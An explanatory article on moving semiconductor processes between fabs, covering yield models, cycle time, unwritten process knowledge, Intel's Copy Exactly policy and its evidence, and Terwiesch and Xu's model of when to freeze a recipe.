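# Semiconductor fab transfers, Intel's Copy Exactly policy and embodied process knowledge

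## How chips are made and why a written recipe is not enough

A semiconductor fab is a factory that makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. It runs a process, the full ordered sequence of steps that turns a blank wafer into finished chips. Chipmakers name processes by generation, such as 0.5 micron in the 1990s and 4 nm or 18A more recently, though the newer names no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip. One process serves many designs. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026), a paper on fab scheduling, reports that two products of the same technology share around 90% of their steps. For each step, engineers keep a recipe, the settings that one machine (called a tool) should use, such as gas flow, temperature, pressure and time.

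A company that wants to make more chips, or make them in another country, has to move a working process from the development fab, where engineers first made it work, to a receiving fab. This is called process transfer. Even with the same tools and recipes, receiving fabs have sometimes turned out fewer working chips than the development fab and spent months finding out why. Intel eventually adopted a policy, Copy Exactly, of duplicating almost everything, including the plumbing. These problems arise from embodied process knowledge, which is whatever makes a process work but is missing from its documents. Following a wafer through production shows why there is so much of it.

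### One wafer's route

*6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), an article written for the Dutch lithography toolmaker ASML, describes the basic sequence. A deposition tool lays a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the wafer. Another tool coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive layer. In lithography, a scanner projects ultraviolet light onto the resist in a pattern taken from a mask, the master template for that layer, and the scanner's optics shrink the pattern. With the more common type of resist, the light makes the exposed areas soluble, and a developer washes them away to leave openings. Etching then removes the film beneath the openings, using either gases or a chemical bath. At some layers, an implanter fires charged ions into the silicon to set how well it conducts, which creates the transistors. The leftover resist is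 then removed, and the sequence repeats for the next layer.

Between these steps, cleaning tools remove particles and chemical residue, polishing tools flatten the surface, and measuring tools check film thickness, line width and the alignment between layers. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and all of them must line up to within nanometres.

Engineers often deliberately distort the pattern on a lithography mask so that printing errors cancel the distortion and produce the pattern they want on the wafer. They calculate the distortion using models fitted to data from the scanners and from test wafers. A mask therefore already contains information about how particular tools and materials behaved when they were measured.

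Published counts of the steps vary widely. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, written when 7 nm was still a forecast, gives 600 to 1,000 or more for an advanced logic process. The Semiconductor Industry Association, in an article reposted by EMSNow, says up to 1,400. Garcia Bardon (2020), in *Semiconductor Manufacturing Footprint*, a slide deck from the Belgian research institute imec, says up to 1,500. In 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* gave "some 5,000 steps" for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the largest maker of advanced logic chips, but cited no source. The counts probably differ partly because people count different things. Semiconductor Engineering describes one way of printing very fine lines that takes about 60 operations, including several rounds of deposition and etching and three further cuts. A looser count might treat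 all of these as a single layer. For the most advanced generation in or near volume production, a count somewhere above 1,000 seems safe.

Mask counts are estimates too. WikiChip puts TSMC's 5 nm process, which went into production in 2020, at around 81 masks. It would have needed about 115 without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, whose much shorter wavelength lets one exposure replace several. TSMC was ramping up its 2 nm process in 2026, but mask totals for that generation are not public. The Korean outlet TheElec reported, according to TrendForce, that the number of EUV layers in Samsung's 2 nm process is in the high twenties, up from 20 at 3 nm. Those are only the most demanding layers, and many others still use older light sources.

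### How an early error reaches the finished chip

Each step works on the surface left by the previous steps. If polishing leaves one side of the wafer slightly high, the scanner cannot keep the whole field in focus, and some features fail to print. The etching tool then cuts the wrong pattern accurately, so its records would show no fault.

In his Berkeley course notes, *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, Leachman (2014) reports several such cases from a survey of five chipmakers' fabs that he and Neil Berglund did in 2002 and 2003. Some fabs found patterns intermittently missing and traced the fault to the levelling of the wafer under the lens. In others, whole films lifted off, sometimes because an earlier cleaning step had been too aggressive. The most widespread problem was the loss of chips near the wafer's edge. No single step caused it, and engineers had to tune lithography, etching, deposition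 and polishing together to fix it.

Fabs check for faults during production, but only on samples. They pull some lots (a lot is usually 25 wafers that travel together), inspect some wafers from each, and typically leave out the chips at the edge. Electrical tests come late. In the fabs that Leachman surveyed, a first test of special structures between the chips usually took place just after the first metal layer, and the full test at the end of the line. A wrong implant dose leaves little that a camera can detect, so it can pass every optical inspection and be found only by an electrical probe weeks later. IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield* points out that a chip with no physical defect can still fail because small variations in its transistors have made one signal path too slow.

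### Yield and the arithmetic of small losses

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Line yield is the share of wafers that get through the whole process without somebody dropping them, skipping a step or running the wrong recipe. Defect density is the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre of wafer.

The simplest model connecting the two assumes that defects land at random, independently of one another, and that a single one is enough to kill a chip. The number of defects on a chip of area A then follows a Poisson distribution with mean A × D, where D is the defect density. The chip works if that number is zero, which has the probability

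Y = exp(−A × D)

If D is 0.1 per square centimetre, a chip of 1 square centimetre has a yield of exp(−0.1), or about 90%. A chip of 8 square centimetres, close to the largest that a scanner can print in one exposure, has a yield of exp(−0.8), or about 45%, even with the same factory and wafers.

A defect density of 0.1 is good. Cutress (2020), in *'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'*, considers anything below 0.5 usually good. Digital Citizen's *Intel 14A Defect Density Progress Could Point to an Earlier 2028 Launch* gives a reported figure of 0.5 for Intel's next process in June 2026, with a target of 0.1 to 0.2 by early 2027. At 0.5, the small chip in the example would yield 61% and the large one about 2%, so a process can be ready for phone chips but far from ready for big AI processors.

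Real defects cluster, so several can land on the same chip and ruin only that one, which makes the formula too pessimistic for large chips. Leachman gives alternatives that let the defect density vary from place to place. The best known, Murphy's model, raises the large chip's estimated yield at D = 0.1 from 45% to 47%, and a variant that assumes much stronger clustering raises it to 56%. He also multiplies by a second factor for losses that do not depend on chip area. The simple version is good enough for rough comparisons, and it is convenient because the total defect density is the sum of the densities for the individual steps.

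Small losses at each step compound over a long process. If a process has 1,000 steps and a chip has a 99.9% chance of surviving each one, about 37% of the chips survive them all (0.999^1000). At 99.99% per step, about 90% survive. For a 1 square centimetre chip, this second case is the same as the D = 0.1 example, because a total of 0.1 defects per square centimetre spread over 1,000 steps allows 0.0001 per step. The usual 300 mm wafer has an area of about 707 square centimetres, so each step can leave at most about one fatal defect per 14 wafers.

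If one step is twice as dirty in the receiving fab as in the development fab, the small chip's yield falls from 90.48% to 90.47%, a change too small to detect in the yield figures. But if all 1,000 steps are twice as dirty, the small chip's yield drops to 82% and the large one's from 45% to 20%, and no single step stands out as the cause. This case is idealised, since real trouble tends to concentrate in a few bad steps, but it shows how a transfer can go wrong even when every tool appears to perform about as well as before.

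### Cycle time and the yield ramp

Cycle time is the calendar time a wafer takes to go through the whole process. The scheduling paper divides it into processing, waiting and transport, and waiting is the largest part. Leachman explained one reason to Semiconductor Engineering: a wafer may spend only a minute under the scanner, but it cannot leave until the rest of its lot has finished, which can take 45 minutes. The lot then joins the queue for the next tool. Queues lengthen as a fab gets busier, so cycle time in a nearly empty fab can be close to the processing time alone, but very expensive machines then stand idle.

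Cycle time is usually measured in days per mask layer. Semiconductor Engineering gives 1 to 1.5 days on average and 0.8 at the best fabs. At the average pace, a process with 81 masks takes 81 to 122 days, or roughly 12 to 17 weeks. The Semiconductor Industry Association gives similar figures of about 12 weeks for the average wafer and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Those figures date from 2021, but *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) still uses them as an order-of-magnitude reference.

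A long cycle time also means that a fault can affect many wafers before anyone sees it. Semiconductor Engineering cites an example from the toolmaker KLA-Tencor, in which a fab has 12,000 lots in progress and processes 4,000 a month, so its cycle time is three months. If a fault occurs at the first step and only the final test can reveal it, up to 12,000 lots may already carry it by the time the first bad result arrives.

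Engineers improve a process through learning cycles, in which they change something, run wafers, measure the result and decide what to change next. If each cycle had to wait for finished wafers, a cycle time of 14 weeks would allow fewer than four a year. Fabs learn faster by running several experiments at once and by sending test wafers through only part of the process, but neither helps much when a fault shows up only in the complete chip. The yield ramp is the period in which a new fab or process climbs from its first wafers to its target yield and volume. IEEE puts it at weeks to months, and the industry association at around 24 weeks. Its length depends a good deal on how many learning cycles the fab needs, and a receiving fab that could start with everything the development fab had learned would need few.

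### Where the unwritten knowledge sits

Some of that learning is in people. When a batch of wafers comes out badly, yield engineers study a wafer map, a picture of which chips failed and where. Leachman lists recurring shapes, including bull's-eyes, doughnuts, "beards" and "bananas", and gives likely causes for some of them. Concentric rings sometimes come from gas escaping from a film and sometimes from a badly calibrated tool. Anyone can copy the list, but it takes an engineer who has seen many rings to decide which cause to pursue first while production waits. Technicians who rebuild vacuum chambers after maintenance also rely on skill gained through hands-on practice.

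Some of what a recipe leaves out is in the individual tools. Two scanners of the same model can both meet their specification and still differ slightly, in their lenses for instance, so a receiving fab that buys the same model may not get an identical machine. All but one of the companies in Leachman's survey had started sending every critical layer of a given wafer through the same scanner. This made the fab less efficient, but yield rose by more than enough to make up for it. None of these companies could identify a particular fault that the change had fixed, only that many categories of failure had each improved a little. Fabs that used several supposedly identical sets of masks, all within specification, also got different yields from them and usually found no clear reason.

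The building and everything that flows into it also affect the chips. ASML describes cleanroom air as about 10,000 times cleaner than the air outside, and fabs control its temperature tightly. By the late 1990s, barometric pressure and the temperature of the rinse water, which engineers had once thought too minor to bother with, were affecting results at Intel. A recipe may set the gas flow at a valve, but what happens in the chamber in the first second after the valve opens also depends on the pipe between them.

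Organisational routines are the easiest of the four to overlook because they look like mere management. They include how long a lot may wait between steps, how often crews service a chamber, and who may alter a recipe. Leachman found that fabs looking for the cause of a bad lot compare such things as the queue time between steps and the time since the last maintenance, neither of which is a tool setting. TSMC has built two formal systems around such routines. One, which it calls One Team, links its researchers with its factory staff, and the other gives its large fabs common recipes, tool configurations and measurements. TSMC says One Team made the transfer of its 2 nm process 20% faster than that of its 3 nm process, but it has not disclosed how long either took. Tom's Hardware admits that its account of how the two systems work is partly guesswork.

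People often call this tacit knowledge. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy and argued that "we can know more than we can tell". His standard examples were skills such as riding a bicycle or recognising a face, which people have but cannot pass on through instructions.

That fits the engineer with the wafer map but not the rinse water. A temperature is easy to write down, so if the documents left it out, nobody had realised it mattered. What fixes one gap does little for the other. If knowledge cannot be put into words, the people who have it must travel, or the newcomers must work beside them long enough to pick it up. Moving people may achieve nothing when nobody has noticed a condition, because even the most experienced engineer in the development fab has always worked in a building where the water was at the right temperature and does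 not know that it matters.

Conditions can go unnoticed for years even when engineers are careful. The fabs in Leachman's survey concentrated on losses for which they had physical evidence. One participant said, "We work on the problems that we can see." Their measurements were too sparse to detect variation within a single chip. Large losses also hid smaller ones, so engineers found many faults that had been present from the beginning only after removing the bigger ones. A development fab can likewise depend on a lucky condition without noticing it, and its engineers have even less reason to look for it because nothing is wrong.

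One remedy is to measure more, so that knowledge nobody had noticed can be written into the specification. But this is slow and works only for things somebody thinks to measure. The fabs that tied each wafer to one scanner took a shortcut by making a rule of what worked before they could explain it. A receiving fab can do the same on a much larger scale by reproducing the conditions under which the process worked, including those nobody has shown to matter.

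## Intel's Copy Exactly method

In the 1980s, before Intel adopted Copy Exactly, its engineers treated process transfers as a good time to make improvements. Chips from any new factory had to go through long quality and reliability tests anyway, so engineers would also buy a newer model of tool, try another supplier or rewrite some recipes. Sometimes they switched to a larger wafer at the same time. This was tolerable at the 1.5 micron generation because a small group of experts could oversee the whole transfer and had few things to check when a result came out wrong.

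The transfer of the 1-micron process from the development fab to three production fabs went badly. The first production fab was a new building, and its yields roughly matched the development fab's at first. Towards the end of the second year their yields diverged, because the development engineers were working on yield while the production engineers were working on volume. The other two fabs were already making different products, and they altered many of the tools and steps to suit their existing practices. Task forces then spent several months raising their yields, while the first fab moved further ahead. In effect, each fab went through the same learning curve on its own.

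Gerry Parker ran Intel's technology development from 1977 and its manufacturing too from about 1988. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Gerhard “Gerry” Parker* (2016), he recalled that a first factory would reach good yields after processing about 100,000 wafers. A second factory would then start with low yields and need another 100,000. These are round figures recalled decades later, but they give a sense of the delay. A fab that starts 5,000 wafers a week takes 20 weeks to process 100,000.

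At the 0.8 micron generation, a reliability problem held up a new factory and a new product for three months, and the factory took about a year to match the yields it was meant to copy. Reliability problems are worse than low yield in one respect, because the affected chips can pass every test at the factory and fail later in a customer's computer. The company therefore cannot sort out the good chips and ship them.

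In the conference paper *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output* (1998), R. A. Gasser, an engineer in Intel's Oregon development group, blamed "uncontrolled engineering innovation" for limiting output at 1 micron and described the method that replaced it. In a talk a month earlier, *Process Integration Overview* (1998), Gasser said that Intel supplied about 80% of the world's microprocessors and had to ramp up each new process in many factories at once. Intel was learning the same lessons several times over, whereas a company with a single fab goes through its learning curve once.

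### How the policy came in

Craig Barrett took charge of Intel's fabs in January 1985 and of all its manufacturing six months later. Japanese competitors were making memory chips far more cheaply, and Intel was about to lose money for six quarters in a row. In Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009), a recorded talk, Barrett said that half a dozen plants nominally ran the same technology, but each had its own tools and recipes and a manager with complete control over them. He said that moving a product from one plant to another was "next to impossible".

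Barrett called a meeting of 21 senior manufacturing executives and told them that every factory would run the same recipe on the same equipment. When one asked whether they would get to vote, Barrett, who had counted them as they came in, said yes, but he had 22 votes. He compared the result to McDonald's, whose French fries taste the same everywhere, and admitted that it "drives a lot of our people nuts".

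Engineers objected to Copy Exactly because they had earned their standing by raising yields, and Intel would now judge them on how faithfully they reproduced somebody else's work. Some resigned over the policy, according to *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (Lécuyer, 2019), a history of Intel's manufacturing based on interviews and company papers. Intel acknowledged that engineers learn at school that copying is cheating, and that companies then reward them for making changes.

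Parker remembered the policy developing much more gradually than Barrett's story of a single decision suggests. In the late 1970s he found that two of Intel's development teams were using different brands of photoresist for no good reason. He put them in a room and gave them two hours to agree on one, or he would toss a coin. He also insisted on the same tools in every factory, and sometimes made suppliers keep building models they wanted to discontinue. When Intel gave up making DRAM memory chips in the mid-1980s, its Oregon team and factory could switch to processor development within a couple of months because the equipment and photoresist were already the same.

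Sources differ on when Copy Exactly began. Intel dated the full method to its 0.5 micron generation, and an internal document of February 1992 set it out for a new factory, Fab 10. Lécuyer puts it in the late 1980s, and quotes an engineering manager who said Intel had made Fab 9 as close as it could to an exact copy of the Oregon fab, including the length of the connections to every valve and water pipe. Yet the December 1991 post-mortem that Intel later cited for its trouble at 0.8 micron concerned "Fab 9.2". Fab 9 and Fab 9.2 may have been different phases of one site, or Intel may have copied the plumbing before it had the controls to keep everything else the same. Either way, the change from the old approach to the new one was gradual, which makes a before-and-after comparison less clear than Intel's charts suggest.

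### The rule and its exceptions

The rule, quoted in WikiChip's *Copy Exactly! (CE!)*, covers "everything which might affect the process, or how it is run". Engineers must copy all of it down to the finest detail unless copying is physically impossible or a change would bring an overwhelming competitive benefit. For example, a European fab has to deal with mains electricity that has a different voltage and frequency from America's.

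Because the policy covers anything that "might" affect the process, an engineer has to copy a pump even if there is a plausible argument that it makes no difference, unless it clearly falls under one of the exceptions. Under the old approach, the engineer could choose a different pump unless somebody had a reason to think the pump mattered.

Intel's engineers kept testing the policy, so the company wrote a list of questions and answers for them. One question was whether the receiving fab could use a different vacuum pump with fewer bends in its pipe if the chamber pressure stayed the same. Intel answered that the difference mattered and the change was not allowed. Matching pressure readings show only that the two systems agree once they have settled. The systems could still behave differently just after a valve opens, age differently, or respond differently to a warm day. Copying the pipe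 exactly was cheaper than trying to test for all of these differences.

Intel had found that barometric pressure, the rinse water and even the length of a hose carrying coolant to an electrode could matter. It described the effect of the hose as catastrophic and the cause as very hard to find. Intel did not explain the mechanism, but a longer hose can reduce the flow of coolant and let the electrode run hotter while every setting on the tool's screen stays the same.

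Barometric pressure also limits what Intel can copy. Oxide films grow faster when more oxygen reaches the silicon, so in a furnace open to the surrounding air, growth depends partly on the weather and the altitude. Intel's New Mexico site is about 1,600 metres above sea level, where air pressure is around a sixth lower than at its Oregon site. Because engineers cannot copy the altitude, they can only control the pressure inside the tool and check that the films come out the same.

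### Matching at four levels

Before Copy Exactly, most transfer teams compared only the finished devices. They considered a transfer successful if the transistors and chips from the two fabs had the same properties, even when the fabs used different processes to make them. Intel replaced this with comparisons at four levels.

The lowest level is the physical inputs, the energy and materials that reach the wafer. Engineers measure gas flows, temperatures, pressures and radio-frequency power in both fabs. They also compare the equipment that produces those inputs, including pipe diameters, circuit board revision numbers and software versions. Next they compare the results of each step on the wafer, such as a film's thickness, electrical resistance and composition.

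At the third level, they build simple test structures that exercise several steps together. One is a capacitor made from an oxide film, which leaks current if the film has weak spots. Another is a long metal line folded back and forth across the wafer. A break anywhere along it stops the current, so a single electrical measurement checks the whole length. They compare the chips themselves only after these tests.

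Checking the inputs first saves a great deal of time. A gas flow takes minutes to measure and a film can be measured the day it is deposited, while a finished chip may take months to produce. The fab can therefore correct most mismatches before it has processed many wafers.

At each level, engineers run formal statistical tests before moving to the next. Measurements from two fabs never match exactly, since film thickness varies from wafer to wafer even on a single tool. The engineers use the tests to decide whether a difference between the fabs is larger than this normal variation would produce. The strictness of the tests matters because a loose test on a handful of wafers will pass almost anything, but Intel did not give its thresholds when it described the method.

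If a comparison fails, the engineers must find the cause and remove it. If they cannot find it, they go back down a level and look for an input they have overlooked. They may not simply adjust settings until the output matches. Intel called it "vitally important" to resist this temptation, and it is probably the hardest part of the method to accept, because adjusting settings is a large part of process engineers' ordinary work.

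Suppose the receiving fab's furnace reads 1,000°C but is really at 990°C, so the oxide film comes out too thin. An engineer who does not know about the temperature error can correct the thickness by heating the wafers for longer, by 9 to 15% on textbook figures. The film then passes its thickness test. But the heat also makes implanted atoms, called dopants, spread through the wafer, and a drop in temperature slows this spreading more than it slows oxide growth. Even with the extra time, the dopants travel roughly 5 to 8% less far than in the development fab. The thickness test does not detect this. It may show up weeks later as transistors that switch at slightly the wrong voltage, and by then another engineer may be adjusting an implant dose to correct the voltage.

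After a few rounds of this, the receiving fab has a set of errors that happen to cancel. Its chips may be good, but a later change can stop the errors from cancelling. If a technician correctly recalibrates the furnace, for example, yields fall. An improvement that works at the development fab can also do harm at the receiving fab because the furnace there runs at the wrong temperature. A mismatch that engineers leave visible is a nuisance, but they can still track it down.

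### Keeping the fabs the same

Even fabs that match perfectly will diverge, because both keep changing. At 1 micron, the first production fab matched the development fab and then drifted away from it. Intel therefore put changes under common control before a transfer began. The Process Change Control Board, which Lécuyer describes as a mixture of senior managers, engineers and technicians, was in charge of changes, and no factory manager could alter the process alone. The development fab and the production fabs all had to adopt an approved change within one week, or on an agreed schedule.

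Production engineers could still pursue good ideas for changing the process, provided that every site adopted the result at the same time. Development engineers also lost some freedom, because they now needed the production engineers' support for their own changes. The development engineers were still finishing the process while the receiving fab was installing its tools, and Intel did not want them to slow down. The new fab therefore had to adopt a stream of changes to a process it did not yet have running.

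Intel treated new tools as changes too. It audited the first tool of each type to arrive in the receiving fab, and engineers recorded on an Equipment Difference Form how the tool differed from the one in the development fab, what risk the difference posed and how they planned to correct it. Managers reviewed each form. The forms gave Intel a written list of the known ways its copy was not exact.

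To find unknown differences, engineers from development and production inspected both fabs together during the transfer and for some time after it. They recorded each difference they found, with a plan for correcting it. Intel also had both fabs work from a single shared set of specifications and training documents, and insisted that there be no local versions, which could slowly diverge.

Suppliers were a constant source of unplanned changes. When a toolmaker improves a valve between orders, it ordinarily helps the customer, but for Intel it meant that two tools with the same model number might no longer be identical. Intel still wanted the better valve, but it wanted it in the development fab first, so that the change could pass to the production fabs in a controlled way. According to WikiChip, a parts supplier submits the first example for approval, and the design is locked once Intel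 approves it. Intel then audits the approved process every year. A replacement part has to fit without causing trouble and match the original in performance, durability and ease of servicing.

Parker also had a rule against unusual tools, which made Copy Exactly easier. When Nikon offered to design a lithography tool specially for microprocessors, he refused and asked for the one that memory makers were buying. Memory makers bought half of Nikon's output, so he could count on Nikon to keep that model working. A fab that depends on unusual tools may be unable to buy more of them after a few years.

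By the 0.35 and 0.25 micron generations, Intel had extended the policy from the process to almost every aspect of the factories, and three fabs on different sites were running more like one large fab. Plant managers from the sites sat on a joint steering committee, with joint teams of engineering managers and engineers below them.

### The people who went with the recipe

Intel acted as if these forms and specifications did not capture everything. When it started up its factory in Ireland, it brought 300 Irish employees to Mountain View, California, to work side by side with the staff of an existing fab. When the Computer History Museum asked Parker whether Intel transferred a process by documenting every setting, he said "pretty much", and then brought up the 300 people. He said engineers today can more or less plug a recipe into a machine and run it, but added "Not quite, but close."

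Intel was still doing this in the 2000s. Redmond Channel Partner's *Intel Revamps Factories for Next-Gen Chips* (2006) describes Fab 12 in Arizona, which Intel had closed for 18 months and refitted with more than 800 machines for its 65 nanometre process, at a cost of $2 billion. About 400 "seed" employees had first spent more than a year at the Oregon fab whose process they were to reproduce. One of them, Erica Anderson, spent 16 months there, and her job in Arizona was to look after two wafer-washing machines.

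Four hundred people for over a year is more than 400 person-years of work, most of it done before Fab 12 had made any chips on the new process. Intel probably wouldn't have paid for this if the documents were sufficient. The seeds had used the tools, seen them break down and worked with the people who had set them up. Copying the tools made that experience much more valuable, because what Anderson learned about a washing machine in Oregon also applied to hers in Arizona. But because Intel used both seeds and copied tools, its results don't show how well a copied fab would do with a new workforce and a complete set of documents.

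### Paint, gloves and humidity

Copy Exactly is best known for its oddest details, which people often repeat without citing a source. The detail about the paint comes from Barrett, who told his Stanford audience that every Intel factory had "the same paint, the same tiles, the same air conditioning". The 2006 report from Fab 12 adds the colour of the workers' gloves and the type of fluorescent lights.

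By these accounts, Intel did copy such things, but neither source gives a case in which they affected any chips. Some care would be reasonable, since paint gives off vapours as it dries, gloves shed particles, and photoresist reacts to some wavelengths of light, which is why lithography areas have yellow lighting. None of this would make the colour of a corridor wall important, and Intel's own 1998 description of the method warns against spending time and money on matching things that have no effect on the process. Barrett may have been exaggerating a little for the students, or Intel may have found it simpler to build from one set of drawings than to argue about every item.

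The case for including humidity on the list is weaker. Intel says that air handlers on a fab's roof bring outside air to specific temperature and humidity criteria before it enters the cleanroom, and fabs that share a specification would presumably share those criteria. But nothing in Intel's description suggests that it tried to reproduce Oregon's climate in Arizona.

### A typing error in a recipe

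The clearest demonstration of the method came when a transfer went slightly wrong during the move to 0.5 micron. Engineers found a subtle problem with the integrity of the very narrow metal lines that connect the transistors. Such a fault has many possible causes. The film might contain impurities or stick badly to the layer below, the etching might cut into the sides of the lines, or a later heating step might stress the metal.

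In a fab that had not copied the original, the engineers would have had to consider every difference between the two sites. Any difference could be the cause, and so could a combination, because process steps affect one another. If there were 40 differences, there would be 780 possible pairs. Intel said that the amount of experimentation grows as a power of the number of variables. For example, doubling the number of differences roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Well-designed experiments can test several differences together, but only if the engineers can switch each one on and off. They can change a gas flow in an afternoon, but replacing an etching tool of a different make or rerouting the pipes behind it takes much longer.

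Intel's engineers had a much shorter search. They reviewed the exceptions they had knowingly allowed and audited the rest for copying mistakes, which left two possible causes. Within a week, a simple experiment on test wafers traced the problem to a typing error made when entering a recipe. Intel estimated that the old approach would have taken many weeks.

That last figure is a guess about something that did not happen, and this is only one case, but the reasoning holds up. Because the development fab was running the same process, engineers could use it to trace the source of a problem. A weakness in the process would appear at both sites, and Intel said it did find such weaknesses at both. A problem that appeared only in the receiving fab had to come from something that differed there.

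Somebody had mistyped a setting that was correct in the recipe; the fault did not come from an overlooked, unwritten condition. Copy Exactly did not prevent the mistake, even with shared documents and audits, but it made the mistake easier to find by leaving so few other differences.

### What happened at 0.5 and 0.25 micron

Intel reported that two new factories came into production at 0.5 micron with the same yields as the development fab. The three then improved together because Intel applied each improvement to all of them at once. It reported much the same at 0.25 micron, using the extended version of the policy. By 1998 Intel described it as routine for a new factory to match the development fab's yield from its first check-out wafer, and it was confident enough to start production quantities immediately. Gasser likewise credited the method with raising output at 0.5, 0.35 and 0.25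 micron. This is a very large improvement on 0.8 micron, where matching yields took a year. Lécuyer says that factories had previously needed two years.

These are Intel's own results, reported by people who had helped to build the system. The company normalised its yield curves for chip size, so they show how closely the fabs matched one another better than they show how many working chips each fab produced. There was also no control group, because Intel did not transfer the 0.5 micron process to one fab by the old method and to another by the new one, which would have been expensive.

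The lack of a comparison matters because Intel was changing much else at the same time. From 1985, Barrett closed the least productive factories, trained engineers and technicians in statistical process control, upgraded cleanrooms and spent hundreds of millions of dollars on automation. Lécuyer reports that Intel's average yield rose from roughly 50% in 1985 to more than 80% in 1992, and that the share of time its tools were in use rose from 20% to 60% by the early 1990s. Most of that improvement came before the 0.5 micron transfers, so it cannot be the result of Copy Exactly in its full form.

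One of these other changes bears directly on transfers. Intel had developed its processes on production lines, where development and production engineers competed for the tools, and some processes went into production before they were ready. In the late 1980s it gave the developers their own large pilot fabs and told them to keep a process until it had high yields and was well controlled. A receiving fab that gets a finished process has less left to learn, whether or not it copies details such as the piping.

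Intel went further than any other chipmaker in copying its factories, but other companies could ramp up production without doing so. According to Lécuyer, Japanese firms used different processes in each plant, yet increased production at least as fast as Intel by raising yields quickly in each one. National Semiconductor centralised its decisions about process changes in the late 1980s but kept different equipment in different fabs.

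Even so, general improvement does not explain why Intel's new fabs equaled established ones from their first wafers. Cleaner air and better-trained technicians should raise yields in every fab, but they give no particular reason for a new fab to match an established one, as copying does. At 1 micron, two of Intel's three receiving fabs had fallen well short of that. Intel seems to have found a combination that worked, with a mature process, a nearly identical factory and several hundred people who had already run the process. Intel used all three together, so it is impossible to tell from these transfers how much each contributed.

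Copy Exactly had other benefits that did not depend on the yield curves. Intel could move a product between factories after checking little more than the masks, and use spare capacity at one site to relieve a bottleneck at another. Customers who understood the method asked for fewer new tests when production moved. Chip buyers normally expected a second company to make any important part, in case the first failed to deliver. Intel had gambled by refusing to license another maker for its 386 processor, introduced in 1985, and identical factories let it argue that it was its own second source.

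Intel was clear that Copy Exactly was not meant for process development. Developing a new generation means trying things that may not work, and the discipline of a transfer would stifle that. Volume production also needs steady improvements. Once a new factory was running stably at high volume, its engineers earned the right to lead them, and Intel recommended trying a new idea at one site and spreading it to the others after it had proved itself. The fabs would then stay matched without being identical at every moment. This is looser than the rule of simultaneous change that applied during a transfer, and somebody has to judge when a factory is ready for the looser rule.

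## The limits of exact copying, in theory and at Intel since 2014

Intel let managers judge when a new factory was ready to start changing the process it had copied. *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004) modelled that decision mathematically. Most earlier models of factory learning implied that a company should change a process most at the start and less over time. Intel did the reverse, and Terwiesch and Xu wanted to know when that would make sense.

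They distinguish between getting better at the current recipe, which they call learning, and adopting a better recipe. A pianist who practises one piece improves at it, but sounds worse for a while after moving on to a harder one. In a fab, the process as people run it usually differs from the written recipe. Learning narrows this gap, and changing the recipe can widen it again. For example, a faster furnace may lower costs, but it needs different temperature settings, so some of what the engineers knew about the old furnace no longer applies.

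### A model of when to freeze a process

Terwiesch and Xu follow two quantities over the life of a product. One is x, the company's knowledge of how to run its current recipe. The other is Q, the total amount by which it has improved the recipe since the start. They change as follows:

dx/dt = αv − βq

dQ/dt = q

Here v is the effort the company puts into learning and q is the rate at which it changes the recipe. The constant α is the knowledge gained per unit of effort, which depends on the engineers, their measuring equipment and how hard the process is to understand. β is the knowledge lost per unit of change, which is large when a process has many steps that affect one another.

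Yield, y(x), rises from zero towards 100% as knowledge grows, and the manufacturing cost per unit, c(Q), falls as the recipe improves. Both have diminishing returns. The company chooses how much to learn, how fast to change the recipe and how many units (k) to make, in order to maximise its total profit over a product life of length T:

∫₀ᵀ [R(y, k) − c(Q)k − c₁(q) − c₂(v)] dt

R is revenue, c₁ is the cost of making changes, and c₂ is the cost of learning. Each working unit costs c(Q)/y(x), so a cheaper recipe doesn't help much if most of the output is scrap.

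The best policy has two thresholds of knowledge. Below the lower one, the company should leave the recipe alone and put its effort into learning. Above the higher one, it should change the recipe as fast as it can, and between the two it should make changes at an intermediate pace. Both thresholds rise as the recipe improves, because the easy savings have already been made.

Freezing the recipe can be the best choice even if changes cost nothing to make. A change destroys the same amount of knowledge whenever the company makes it, but a unit of knowledge adds more to yield when the company has little of it. Early in the ramp, the chips lost to the disruption can therefore be worth more than the savings from a cheaper recipe, though later the savings are worth more.

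The following worked example is not in the paper, although it uses the paper's sample numbers. Yield is 1 − exp(−0.05x) and the unit cost is 1 + 8exp(−0.05Q). The company makes 5 units per period and sells the good ones for 10 each. A unit of recipe change destroys 1.5 units of knowledge. If the company makes one unit of change to the original recipe, it saves 1.95 per period in manufacturing costs at any level of knowledge, but the sales it loses vary a great deal:

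| Knowledge before the change | Yield before | Yield after | Sales lost per period | Cost saved per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5% | 2.5% | 3.52 | 1.95 |
| 8 | 33.0% | 27.7% | 2.61 | 1.95 |
| 14 | 50.3% | 46.5% | 1.93 | 1.95 |
| 20 | 63.2% | 60.3% | 1.43 | 1.95 |

With these numbers, the change breaks even at a yield of about 50%. The money amounts are not realistic (at a yield of 33% the company takes in about 16 per period and spends 45 on manufacturing), but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

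When Terwiesch and Xu solved the full problem with a starting knowledge of 2, the best plan was to change nothing for the first two of ten periods. Changes then begin before the break-even point in the table, because rapid change is disproportionately expensive in their example and an earlier start allows a slower pace. With a starting knowledge of 8, the best plan was to speed up changes until about the third period and then slow down, since a change made near the end has little time to recover its cost.

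A freeze is most worthwhile when the company understands the process poorly at the start, learns slowly and loses a lot of knowledge with each change. A short product life and steeply rising demand also favour it, because low early yields then do more damage. Leading-edge chipmaking largely fits this description. On this analysis, shorter product lives and more difficult processes strengthen the case for Copy Exactly, although some suppliers and industry observers argued around 2000 that larger wafers, finer lines and shorter product lives had made it out of date.

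Terwiesch and Xu also considered a pilot plant, which has no sales to protect. In that case, the company does best by learning and changing the recipe at a steady rate throughout. This is consistent with Intel's advice not to use Copy Exactly during development.

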